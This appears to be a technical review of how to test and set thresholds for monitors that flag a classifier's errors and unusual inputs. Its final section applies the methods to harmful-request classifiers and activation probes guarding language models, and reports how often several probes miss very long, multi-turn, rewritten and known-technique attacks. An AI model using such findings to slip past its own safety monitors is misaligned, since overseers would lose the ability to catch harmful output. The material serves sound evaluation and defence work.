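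Their results for near novelty vary more than this conclusion suggests. With a large pretrained network, a distance-based monitor also did best on near novelty for CIFAR100 and SVHN, but it did worst on photographs of wild animals. The dataset can evidently matter as much as the kind of threat, so a single near-novelty set is not enough to represent the category.

Jaeger and colleagues also remove errors on ordinary images when they test a monitor on new classes, because those errors would dilute the result. Removing them solves the problem of the adversarial set whose recall rose from 14% to 32%, but the monitor must then be tested separately on ordinary images.

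*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that runs 19 monitors and sorts test data into noise, other image changes, attacks, unseen objects, unseen surroundings and completely unrelated images. The tool reports a result for each type because the team considers an average "non-transparent and possibly biased". On a network for handwritten digits, a monitor called GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.89 for images with random noise, the highest of the 19, but an AUROC of 0 for digits with inverted colours, because it gave them lower rejection scores than ordinary digits.

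Some of the tool's other figures need checking. The energy score and the maximum logit usually rank inputs almost identically, but their AUROCs add up to 0.99 or 1.00 for every type of image, so one of the two scores probably has the wrong sign. A wrong sign could not explain GradNorm's swing between 0.89 and 0, because reversing its score would only change those values to 0.11 and 1.

Hardware also affected the results. Two distance-based monitors separated inverted digits perfectly on a GPU but had an AUROC of only 0.12 on a CPU. Azeem and colleagues traced this to a calculation that turns rounding differences of about a millionth into very large ones. A test report should therefore name the hardware, and engineers should run the final test on the kind of hardware the system will use.

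The same unevenness appears in a different task, detecting that a whole stream or batch of inputs has changed. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a monitor detected gradual change in 17 of 20 trials but missed attacks on its own classifier in 38 of 40.

### When threats arrive together

Dang and colleagues' second reason is that a network is unlikely to meet several threats at once. This holds when both threats are rare and unrelated, but not when one of them is common. Suppose 2% of a car's camera frames show an unknown object and 30% come from night drives, which the training data lacked. If the two are unrelated, only 0.6% of all frames show an unknown object at night, but these make up 30% of the frames with unknown objects. A monitor that catches 90% of unknown objects by day and 50% at night would catch 78% overall, but testing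 it only on daytime images of unknown objects would give 90%.

A single change can also cause both threats. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* notes that changes in how a system operates may cause both covariate and semantic shift at once. For instance, a delivery robot that moves to another country may encounter new signs and new weather at the same time.

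Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *MUAD*, built a collection of computer-generated street scenes with this in mind. The task is to assign a class to every pixel. The training images show clear weather and leave out nine classes, including bears, cows and motorcycles. Among the seven test sets are one with unknown objects in clear weather and two that combine unknown objects with medium or severe fog, rain or snow. These are the AUROCs for recognising the unknown objects with two monitoring methods on the same type of network:

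| Method | Clear weather | Medium fog, rain or snow | Severe fog, rain or snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.862 | 0.635 | 0.602 |
| Softmax confidence averaged over randomised runs | 0.844 | 0.751 | 0.686 |

The plain softmax score is slightly better in clear weather and clearly worse in bad weather. A developer who tested only with unknown objects would have picked the wrong method for a car that drives in the rain. Testing only in bad weather would not have shown how well a method recognizes unknown objects.

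Part of the drop may come from the labels, as in the full-spectrum tests, because the network itself became much less accurate. The average overlap between its predicted regions and the true ones fell from 57% in clear weather to 19% in severe weather.

Combined threats can also be easier to detect. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) used three statistical tests to detect changes in batches of 1,000 images. On CIFAR10, the tests detected about 60% of the changes that altered both the images and the mix of classes, but at most 7% of the adversarial changes. Because the tests were applied to batches rather than single images, these results are weak evidence about a monitor's recall. They do suggest that a combination should be tested before anyone assumes it is harder or easier to detect.

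Separate sets are therefore a starting point, to which test builders can add combined sets for the pairs of threats they expect. They cannot add every pair, because nine threats from three categories, like those of Dang and colleagues, give 27 pairs that cross categories, before anyone varies the severity. Test builders should choose pairs based on the system's intended use.

To test a monitor on unknown objects at night, test builders need four groups of images: known objects by day, known objects at night, unknown objects by day and unknown objects at night. As with borrowed datasets, the known objects show whether the monitor is reacting to the new class or just to the dark. Darkening the existing novelty images is an easy way to make a first version, but it has the same limits as any artificial shift.

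Every image in a combined set contains both threats, whereas a pool mixes images that contain different threats. *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (2023) describes a competition that drew its test images at random from the MUAD test images. About 71% of those images come from the three sets with unknown objects, so the proportions reflect how many images of each kind Franchi and colleagues had generated. A single score on that mixture cannot show whether a method failed on the weather, the unknown objects or both.

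### How can several results give one verdict?

A list of ten recalls does not settle which monitor to choose or whether to install it. There are several ways to condense the list, and each reflects a different judgement about which failures matter.

A cautious team can compare monitors by their worst result. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) tested monitors of ImageNet classifiers on five kinds of unusual image, including computer-generated pictures and photographs with objects from several known classes. The table shows AUROCs with OOD labels for four monitors of a vision transformer, a type of image network. The last column is derived from the paper's figures.

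| Monitor | New classes | Attacks | Generated | Corrupted | Several objects | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| GradNorm | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Distance, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The distance from the last layer has the best average of any single monitor tested, and GradNorm has the best worst-case result. The distance over all layers has a higher average than MSP but is far worse than chance on photographs with several objects.

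Guille-Escuret and colleagues also tried to remove the weak spots by combining several scores in a statistical model. With the vision transformer, one combination averaged 0.84, and its worst result was 0.73. With an older network, the same combination's average only matched the best single monitor's, and its worst result was 0.54.

Worst-case reporting also has a weakness, because a threat the system will never face can determine the result. In the running example, the worst recall is the 10% on attacks, which hardly matters for a camera that no attacker can reach. As with several attacks, the worst result also depends on how many sets are on the list, so test builders must choose the list before the test. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting a classifier's accuracy on new data, similarly tests only on the worst subgroup for some datasets, which its builders chose in advance from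 earlier experiments.

### Weights from a hazard analysis

In a hazard analysis, engineers list what can go wrong, how often it may happen and how much harm it would do. This gives them a reason for each weight. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of inputs from source $k$ in operation, $e_k$ the error rate of $f$ on them, $r_k$ the monitor's recall and $c_k$ the harm from one missed error. The expected harm per input from missed errors is

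$$H = \sum_k \pi_k\, e_k\, (1-r_k)\, c_k.$$

Suppose that 100,000 inputs in operation include 1,000 shifted images and 100 novel ones, and that missing a novel object does 1,000 times as much harm as missing any other error. With the error rates and recalls of the running example, the calculation is:

| Source | Inputs | Errors | Missed errors | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98,900 | 6,923 | 2,769 | 2,769 |
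| Shifted | 1,000 | 450 | 225 | 225 |
| Novel | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 |

Ordinary images account for 92% of the missed errors, but novel objects account for 77% of the harm. If missing a novel object were only 100 times as bad, their share would fall to 25%. The result depends on these estimates, so engineers should repeat the calculation with different values. When Azeem and colleagues' tool tunes a monitor, it similarly tries several sets of weights and shows the result for each.

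Deliberate attacks do not fit into this sum because an attacker can choose how often to attack, which makes past frequency a poor guide to $\pi_k$. A monitor that catches only 10% of attacks also gives the attacker a reason to continue. If attacks are a realistic possibility, they need a separate requirement.

### Ranks and reliability scores

Rank tests answer a narrower question, namely whether one monitor beats another more consistently than chance would explain. For a Friedman test, researchers rank the monitors on each set, average the ranks and check whether the averages differ more than they would by chance. If they do, the Nemenyi test compares the monitors in pairs. With $k$ monitors and $N$ sets, two average ranks must differ by at least

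$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $q$ is 2.343 for three monitors at the usual 5% level. Ferreira and colleagues used this procedure on their MCC values. ODIN had the best average rank, but the differences were not significant. With three monitors and 79 sets, $CD$ is 0.37, so an average rank of 1.8 would not be significantly better than one of 2.1.

The test assumes that the sets are independent, although most of the 79 came from the same two collections of images. A threat with more sets also has more influence on the ranking. Only three sets contained new classes, so novelty had almost no influence. Dang and colleagues avoided this imbalance by using three sets from each category. Ranks also discard the size of each difference, so a monitor that wins narrowly on eight sets and fails completely on the ninth still has an excellent average rank.

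A reliability score goes further and combines the monitor's results with the classifier's own. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, give a system five scores from 0 to 1. They cover accuracy on ordinary data (ID), robustness to distribution shift (DS), robustness to attacks (ADV), how well the system's confidence matches its accuracy (CAL), and OOD detection. The holistic reliability score is their weighted average:

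$$s_{HR} = w_{ID}s_{ID} + w_{DS}s_{DS} + w_{ADV}s_{ADV} + w_{CAL}s_{CAL} + w_{OOD}s_{OOD}.$$

Corso and colleagues say that the application should determine the weights, but they use equal weights throughout. A system with scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.85 then gets the same average, 0.72, as one with 0.75, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.70, although the first has almost no defence against attacks. They acknowledge that the average loses detail and call it one tool among others.

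The score is also unsuitable for choosing a monitor. Its detection part averages the AUROCs of four different monitors, because the score is meant to rate the underlying network. It also pools several OOD datasets into one, so the size of each dataset affects the result, as in the running example. The team's own evidence favours reporting the five properties separately, because they were largely independent across more than 500 models. A good score on one is therefore little evidence of a good score on the others.

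Engineers can reach a single verdict without averaging. Before the test, they set a minimum recall for each relevant threat and each expected combination of threats, along with a maximum false rejection rate. They approve a monitor only if it meets every limit. If the minimums were 85% for novelty and 60% for shifted images, the monitor in the running example would pass the first with 90% but fail the second with 50%. The engineers would reject it and know that they had to improve its handling of shifted images.

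## How are tuning data kept apart from test data?

A monitor's recall and false rejection rate depend on its threshold, which engineers have to choose before the monitor goes into use. They need one set of data to choose the threshold and another to test the monitor at that threshold. If both sets come from the same images, or even from the same kind of threat, the monitor will perform better in the test than in use.

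### A good AUROC with a bad threshold

Dang and colleagues describe a monitor for a CIFAR10 classifier that scores each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the image's features are from those of the training examples. The threat was the FGSM adversarial attack. They set the threshold in six ways, pairing each of three tuning sets with each of two measures of success, and tested every threshold on the same evaluation set. "Balanced F1" in the table is F1 computed after copying examples of the rarer class.

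| Tuning data | Measure maximised | Recall | Specificity | g-mean | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Balanced F1 | 0.971 | 0.549 | 0.730 | 0.848 |
| In-distribution + FGSM | Balanced F1 | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.848 |
| In-distribution + other threats | Balanced F1 | 0.937 | 0.649 | 0.780 | 0.848 |
| In-distribution | g-mean | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.848 |
| In-distribution + FGSM | g-mean | 0.879 | 0.713 | 0.791 | 0.848 |
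| In-distribution + other threats | g-mean | 0.613 | 0.843 | 0.719 | 0.848 |

The AUROC is the same in every row because it covers all possible thresholds. Yet the monitor misses 3% of the errors with one threshold and 39% with another, and it rejects between 16% and 45% of the correct predictions.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If every error scored 0.501 and every correct prediction 0.500, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a tiny drift in the scores would put both groups on the same side of the threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) proposes the area under the threshold curve, a measure that penalises such poor separation. This measure also summarises many thresholds, so engineers still have to measure recall and the false rejection rate at the threshold they will use.

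A threshold can also stop working while the AUROC stays high. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied a network that finds cars in laser scans of a street. They chose a threshold in clear weather that limited the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, then used it unchanged in rain. The share exceeded the limit, although the AUROC had not fallen. They got this result by treating every scan as independent. Neighbouring scans are so alike that it is more appropriate to count whole recordings, but the study had too few recordings to show whether the limit held.

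### Searching the sorted scores

Dang and colleagues find thresholds with a standard search that Avi Arampatzis and André van Hameran described in 2001. The program scores every prediction in the tuning set and sorts the scores. It then calculates a chosen measure, such as F1 or g-mean, at every position in the list and sets the threshold where the measure is best.

Suppose a tuning set has ten predictions. The seven correct ones score 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40 and 0.62, and the three errors score 0.20, 0.55 and 0.81. Raising the threshold past a correct prediction's score lets the monitor accept that prediction without lowering recall, so the best threshold is always just below an error's score. That leaves three candidates, which the table compares with rejecting everything.

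| Position of the threshold | Errors rejected | Correct predictions rejected | g-mean | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below all scores | 3 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Between 0.12 and 0.20 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 7 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Between 0.40 and 0.55 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Between 0.62 and 0.81 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Both measures are best when the threshold is between 0.40 and 0.55. Any threshold in that range gives the same result on these ten predictions, but a new error that scores 0.50 would be rejected at 0.45 and accepted at 0.54. With few errors in the tuning set, the choice is partly arbitrary. The search also fits the threshold to these particular images, so the g-mean of 0.76 is probably too optimistic for new ones.

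### Knowing the threat in advance

Splitting the images into two halves, one for tuning and one for evaluation, removes that optimism, but the threshold still has an advantage if both halves come from the same attack. For example, a threshold tuned on half of a set of PGD images already suits the scores that PGD produces in the other half. Engineers don't have this advantage in use, because they have no sample of the next attack to tune on.

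*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) reports that most methods at the time chose their settings using samples from the same out-of-distribution dataset on which they were then tested.

In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) proposed a remedy called OD-test, which uses three datasets instead of two. The source dataset provides the ordinary images, a second provides unfamiliar images for tuning, and a third provides different unfamiliar images for testing. For example, a team might tune a CIFAR10 classifier's monitor on pictures of clothing and test it on CIFAR100. The ordinary images are also split into separate sets for training, tuning and testing. The procedure runs through every suitable combination of tuning and test datasets and averages the accuracy.

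Shafaei and colleagues compared this with the usual two-dataset evaluation, using 46 pairs and 308 triplets of datasets. The clearest case was a network trained directly to separate ordinary images from one unfamiliar dataset. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its accuracy fell to 68% when the unfamiliar images came from a third. Guessing would have given 50%, since the two groups were equally large. Even the best method averaged less than 80% accuracy.

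Methods with more adjustable parts generally lost more accuracy. A whole network can learn what one unfamiliar dataset looks like, but a threshold is a single number and can store very little about it. It was therefore still unclear how much knowing the threat helps in choosing a threshold.

### Four tuning sets compared

Dang and colleagues took up this question with 24 monitors (four methods on each of six networks) and nine threats. Each threat in turn served as the target, the one on which they tested the monitor, and the other eight formed a pool. After a random split into halves, the evaluation set always consisted of the second half of the in-distribution images and the second half of the target images. They built the tuning set in four ways:

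| Tuning set | In-distribution, first half | Target threat, first half | Other eight threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution only | Yes | – | – |
| With target | Yes | Yes | – |
| With pool | Yes | – | Yes |
| With both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tuning set with the target represents a team that correctly predicted the threat, perhaps through a safety analysis. The tuning set with the pool represents a team that collects whatever difficult images it can find and hopes they will prepare the monitor for a new threat. All labels recorded whether $f$ was right.

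The first round of 864 experiments maximised plain F1 and produced the 116 monitors that rejected the entire evaluation set. The cause is the share of errors in the tuning set. If this share is $\pi$, a monitor that rejects everything earns

$$F1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

Rejecting everything gives an F1 of only 0.13 when 7% of predictions are errors, as in the in-distribution half of the running example. But suppose the target is a novelty set and each of the other eight threats has 10,000 images, with the running example's error rates. The tuning set with the pool then contains 60,850 errors among 85,000 images, or 72%, and rejecting everything gives an F1 of 0.83. A threshold that rejects 70% of the errors and 15% of the correct predictions gives only 0.80, so the search selects a useless monitor that rejects everything.

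Dang and colleagues tried two solutions. The first was oversampling, which copies examples of the rarer class until the two classes are closer in size. If errors and correct predictions were equally common in the invented case, rejecting everything would score 0.67 and the sensible threshold would score 0.76. The second was to maximise g-mean, which is 0 whenever a monitor rejects everything, however many errors the set contains.

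Oversampling moved the threshold in the direction the formula suggests. It lowered recall and raised specificity when the tuning set included the pool, and did the opposite when the tuning set held only in-distribution data, where errors are the rarer class. Oversampled F1 gave higher recall than g-mean with all four tuning sets, while g-mean gave higher precision and specificity.

### What helped and what did not

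Tuning with the target threat gave the best results, as expected, since that tuning set most closely resembles the evaluation set. Published results based on such tuning therefore overstate how well a monitor handles an unexpected threat.

Adding the target to the pool made no significant difference. If all the sets have 10,000 images, the 5,000 target images are only 1/18 of the combined tuning set, too few to move the threshold much.

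A team that does not know the threat can tune on in-distribution data alone or add the pool. Adding the pool did better than in-distribution data alone with oversampled F1 but worse with g-mean, so Dang and colleagues compared the better version of each option. In-distribution data alone with g-mean gave significantly higher g-means on the evaluation sets (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), and the two versions did not differ significantly on F1 (p = 0.2). They recommend using in-distribution data alone, with g-mean, when the threat is unknown.

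The FGSM example shows how pooling threats can misplace the threshold. Some threats cause errors with low rejection scores, because the monitor can barely distinguish the altered images from normal ones. Others produce unusual images that $f$ still classifies correctly but that have high rejection scores. A pool therefore contains both errors with very low scores and correct predictions with very high ones. Oversampled F1 puts more weight on catching errors, so the low-scoring errors pull the threshold too low. g-mean also rewards specificity, so the high-scoring correct predictions push the threshold too high, which is why recall is only 0.613 in the last row of the first table.

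In-distribution errors also have low scores, since they occur on ordinary images. A threshold tuned on them alone tends to be somewhat low, so the monitor catches more errors but also rejects more correct predictions. In the example, g-mean tuning on in-distribution data gave a recall of 0.909, compared with 0.879 when the FGSM images were included.

### How far do these findings reach?

The statistical tests compared ranks, so a tiny p-value does not mean a large difference. Dang and colleagues chose the FGSM example because it had the largest differences between tuning sets among the monitors with an AUROC above 0.8. Even there, leaving out the target threat lowered the g-mean by only 0.004 when they tuned with g-mean, although they note that in-distribution tuning did unusually well in this case. The 216 results for each tuning set come from only six networks, two for each of three datasets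 of small images, so they are far from independent and the p-values overstate the evidence.

The pool also had advantages that a team facing a truly unknown threat would lack. When FGSM was the target, the pool still contained PGD and DeepFool, which attack the same classifier in a similar way. If the shifted and adversarial images came from the same test photographs, as seems likely, the pool also contained altered copies of photographs in the evaluation half. Both should have helped, but tuning on the pool still gave worse results than tuning on in-distribution data with g-mean. A pool without these advantages would probably do no better.

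Dang and colleagues suggest that future research test a narrower pool, which remains untried. Tuning on PGD and DeepFool alone might prepare a monitor well for FGSM, because the six unrelated threats would no longer spread the scores. Shafaei and colleagues gave the opposite advice in 2018, saying that tuning outliers should be as varied as possible. They did not test this advice, since their experiments used one tuning dataset at a time. Variety may still help when a monitor has many settings to learn and could otherwise specialise in one dataset.

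Tuning with the target, the best strategy in the study, also has a practical problem. It gives a different threshold for each of the nine threats, but a deployed monitor has only one threshold, and the threat it will face isn't known in advance. Tuning on in-distribution data gives a single threshold for all nine.

### Balance or a fixed limit?

Many papers set the threshold without a search, choosing the value at which the monitor accepts 95% of correct predictions. Dang and colleagues found that maximising g-mean gave better F1 and g-mean with all four tuning sets, while the 95% rule gave better precision and specificity. They judged the thresholds largely by how well they balance recall and specificity, which favours maximising g-mean.

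That balance would suit few systems. When tuned on in-distribution data using g-mean, the monitor in the FGSM example rejected 32% of correct predictions. By the earlier cost formula, a monitor with the same rates in a system where 1% of predictions are wrong would be worth using only if a missed error were about 35 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

Engineers who know how many correct predictions they are willing to lose can choose a threshold more simply. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall for any threat, so if the limit applies to ordinary inputs, the best threshold is the lowest one that stays within it. They can find it without threat data. The tool by Azeem and colleagues offers a related compromise, as it can tune a monitor for a chosen threat while keeping its accuracy on in-distribution data above a set minimum. It uses separate images for tuning and testing.

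Conformal prediction, a family of methods with statistical guarantees, shows where to put such a threshold. Engineers sort the scores of the $n$ correct predictions in the tuning set and take the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false rejection rate. For 4,650 correct predictions and a limit of 5%, this is the 4,419th lowest score. On average over possible tuning sets, the monitor will then reject at most 5% of new correct predictions, provided that they come from the same source. This method also works for very accurate classifiers. If $f$ makes only 25 errors on the tuning half, a g-mean search depends heavily on those few images, whereas the conformal threshold uses only the correct predictions.

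### What has later work found?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the four-way comparison on larger images or newer networks. In their 2026 runway study, Dario and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 study, derived the limits of their OOD monitor from training data and did not compare tuning sets. Several recent papers test parts of the question.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that the ranking of detectors could change with the tuning set. They suggest making the tuning data from the training data. They withhold some classes, retrain the network on the rest and look for the monitor settings that best separate the withheld classes from the others. After repeating this with different random choices, they apply the best settings to the original network. For CIFAR10, they retrained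 50 networks.

The choice of tuning data mattered much more for complicated monitors. With a CIFAR100 classifier and handwritten digits as the novel inputs, a monitor with seven settings had an AUROC of 0.52 after tuning on random noise and 0.79 after tuning on withheld classes. A monitor with one setting scored 0.83 with either tuning set. This fits what Shafaei and colleagues found in 2018. But Mondal and colleagues used OOD labels and maximised AUROC, so their results apply to tuning the settings that shape the score, not to choosing the threshold.

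*Data-Efficient Unknown Attack Detection in IoT Networks Using Pretrained Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing the threshold for a system that detects attacks on networks of connected devices. It treats each known type of attack in turn as unknown, finds the threshold with the best F1 for that type, and averages these thresholds. Because each search covers only one type, the spread of scores across pooled types doesn't affect it. But the average can still be wrong for every type, for example if half of them need a threshold of 0.2 and the other half need 0.6, which gives an average of 0.4.

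Tuning on in-distribution data alone has become common in robotics. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets a conformal threshold using successful runs under familiar conditions, then applies it unchanged to shifted versions of the tasks. The paper states that the conformal guarantee covers only successful runs under familiar conditions.

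That restriction matters because other studies found large gaps between the intended and actual false rejection rates. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), detectors calibrated on training data falsely rejected test data at 1.94 times the intended rate, so a 5% target would become nearly 10%. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for detectors of harmful requests to language models. One detector, used with four different models, was set to reject at most 5% of a curated collection of harmless requests, but it falsely rejected 12% to 27% of requests from real users.

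Dang and colleagues could not have seen this problem, because both halves of their in-distribution data came from the same test split. Their advice to tune on in-distribution data therefore works only if those data resemble what the system receives in ordinary use. Moving the threshold afterwards can also make the monitor reject too many correct predictions. In Patel and Jung's experiments, the thresholds that did meet the limit under new conditions rejected most of the correct detections.

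### A splitting protocol

These steps combine the designs of Shafaei et al. and Dang et al. with the precautions above. They require an in-distribution test split that engineers have not used for any training.

1. **Write down the rules first.** Before running any monitor, the team records its limits for recall and false rejections and the measure that will decide the threshold. It also lists the threats and notes which of them the safety analysis predicts.

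2. **Split the sources before altering anything.** The team divides the original photographs at random between tuning and evaluation, keeps images from one source together, and only then creates the altered versions for all the threats. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the same rule to robots, where all steps of one run must stay in one part.

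3. **Set aside separate data for choosing between monitors.** Picking the best of many monitors is also a form of tuning. If 20 equally good monitors each catch 80% of errors, and the team measures this on 350 errors, the best result will be around 84% by luck alone if their results are independent. The tuning side therefore needs one part for choosing the monitor and its settings and another for setting the threshold. Patel and Jung similarly use separate data to fix the candidate thresholds, select one and test it.

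4. **Keep some threats out of tuning completely.** Predicted threats may appear on both sides, in different images. To test the monitor against the unexpected, the team removes a whole family from the tuning side, for example all adversarial attacks, and uses it only for evaluation. It then repeats the procedure with each of the other families left out. Removing FGSM while keeping PGD would test only for a new member of a familiar family.

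5. **Set one threshold.** With a fixed limit on false rejections, the team uses the correct predictions among the in-distribution tuning images. Without one, it can maximise g-mean on all the in-distribution tuning images. It adds threat images only for a threat that it has good reason to expect, and avoids a general pool.

6. **Freeze everything and run the evaluation once.** The team saves the file lists, the version of $f$, the monitor's settings and the threshold. It then reports the false rejection rate on ordinary images and the recall for each threat at that threshold, marking the threats that played a part in tuning.

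7. **Compare the two sides.** With 4,650 independent correct predictions on each side and a false rejection rate of 5%, chance alone rarely produces a difference of more than about 0.9 percentage points. A larger gap suggests that the two sides differ in some way, for example because images from one camera all ended up on the same side. A small gap does not rule out leakage, since copies on both sides would also make the results agree.

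8. **Replace the evaluation data after any change.** A monitor that the team adjusts after the test needs new images for the next one and, for any threat that is supposed to be unknown, a new threat as well.

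## Does the design work for classifiers that watch language models?

The same kinds of test data are useful for monitors of language models. But people disagree more about what such a monitor should reject, and the threats are harder to separate.

A language model writes a reply to a request, called a prompt. Companies add monitors to block, for example, requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. One kind of monitor is a text classifier, which reads the prompt, the reply or both. It may be a small model trained for this task, or a general-purpose language model that engineers ask whether a text is harmful. The other kind is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the language model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes the text. The language model computes these anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*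 describes a system that uses both kinds, with a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

### Who decides what is harmful?

$f$ is either right or wrong about a photograph of a cat because the photograph has a true class. A request for help with chemistry has no such class, so whether a monitor should reject it depends on a policy that someone has to apply to every test example. The policy in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is a list of permitted and restricted topics. It permits explaining high-school chemistry but not helping with the purification of restricted chemicals.

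*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) labels the request itself. A harmful request counts as positive even if the language model would have refused it without a monitor. As with OOD labels, test builders can reuse these labels for every language model, but the results do not show how much harm the monitor prevents.

Sharma and colleagues also judged the monitored model's answers, using only attacks that had drawn a harmful answer from a model without safety training. This is closer to error labels, but someone has to decide how much detail makes an answer harmful. In one of their tests, an answer counted as harmful if it was half as detailed as that of a model without safeguards. In another, it had to cover a quarter of the same topics and meet some further conditions. They acknowledge that harmless knowledge was hard to distinguish from usable instructions with their grading method,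 which awards points for expected details.

Even the label of a single request can be uncertain, because a request to find weaknesses in a program could come from its owner or from an attacker. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, suspect that wrong labels explain some of the poor results in their tests on cyberattacks. *CourtGuard* (2026) examines whether labels in public test sets change under a different policy. For one well-known set of harmless prompts, it predicts few changes, mostly where the facts are ambiguous, such as whether personal information is public or private.

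Waibl and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by leaving out borderline cases. Their main set has 1,400 prompts, 100 for each of 11 categories of harm and 300 harmless ones, and two of the researchers approved every prompt. For a second set, which pairs prompts with replies, one researcher read only 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs. Leaving out borderline cases makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the requests a monitor is most likely to get wrong.

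Wrong labels matter most when the false rejection rate is very low. Suppose a monitor rejects 30 of 30,000 prompts labelled harmless, a rate of 0.1%. If 15 of those 30 are actually attacks, half of the monitor's apparent mistakes are correct decisions. Experts can easily reread the 30 prompts, mixed with accepted ones so that the experts don't know which prompts the monitor rejected.

Mistakes are easier to define when a language model works as an agent, which carries out a task in steps and can call external tools such as a financial database. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict, just before each step, whether the agent needs a tool. Their dataset records the correct next action, so they could identify the steps where the agent failed to call a tool it needed. The probe flagged about 258 of 343 such failures (75%). In the main test on held-out data,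 it raised a false alarm on 225 of the 966 steps that needed no tool (23%).

### Nine test sets for one task

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to the full design. They tested monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using separate sets for ordinary traffic, harmless security questions, shifted inputs and adversarial prompts. Every harmful set concerned cyberattacks, so they did not test new categories of harm.

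The table shows their results for four monitors. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a general-purpose language model that they asked for a verdict. The other three are probes, which score each token (a word or part of a word) and combine the scores in different ways. The linear probe takes a plain average over the whole text. The attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights learned in training. The sliding-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average.

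| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Linear probe | Attention probe | Sliding-window probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts rejected** | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, very long | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Security questions | 14.1% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% |
| Security conversations | 19.7% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
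| Very long | 6.1% | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% |
| Over several turns | 13.5% | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| Known attack techniques | 8.7% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 20.7% | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% |

The team tuned each probe's threshold on separate data. They weighted a false rejection of an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false rejection of a harmless security question. They deliberately made the tuning data different from the test data. The ordinary short prompts in the test were all about programming, and none of those used for tuning were.

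### How often does a monitor reject ordinary requests?

Companies that run a language model can test a monitor on real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a month-long trial of their monitor alongside the normal operation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of requests.

Nobody had labelled this traffic, so the figure is a flag rate, which includes harmful requests that the monitor was right to flag. It still limits the false rejection rate. With $\pi$ for the share of harmful requests, $r$ for recall and $\varphi$ for the false rejection rate,

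$$\text{flag rate} = \pi r + (1-\pi)\varphi, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varphi \le \frac{\text{flag rate}}{1-\pi}.$$

If harmful requests are rare, the monitor rejects at most about 0.05% of harmless ones. The flag rate gives no information about how many harmful requests the monitor missed.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this figure of 0.05% with the previous system's 0.38%. Sharma and colleagues had measured the 0.38% as the increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, which is only 19 more refusals. Cunningham and colleagues also ran their own version of the older design on production traffic and measured 0.073%. Most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore seems to come from something other than the new design, such as the choice of thresholds. The false rejection rate also depends on the policy. When Sharma and colleagues used the same training method with a different list of rules,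 the rate on production traffic was about 1.74%.

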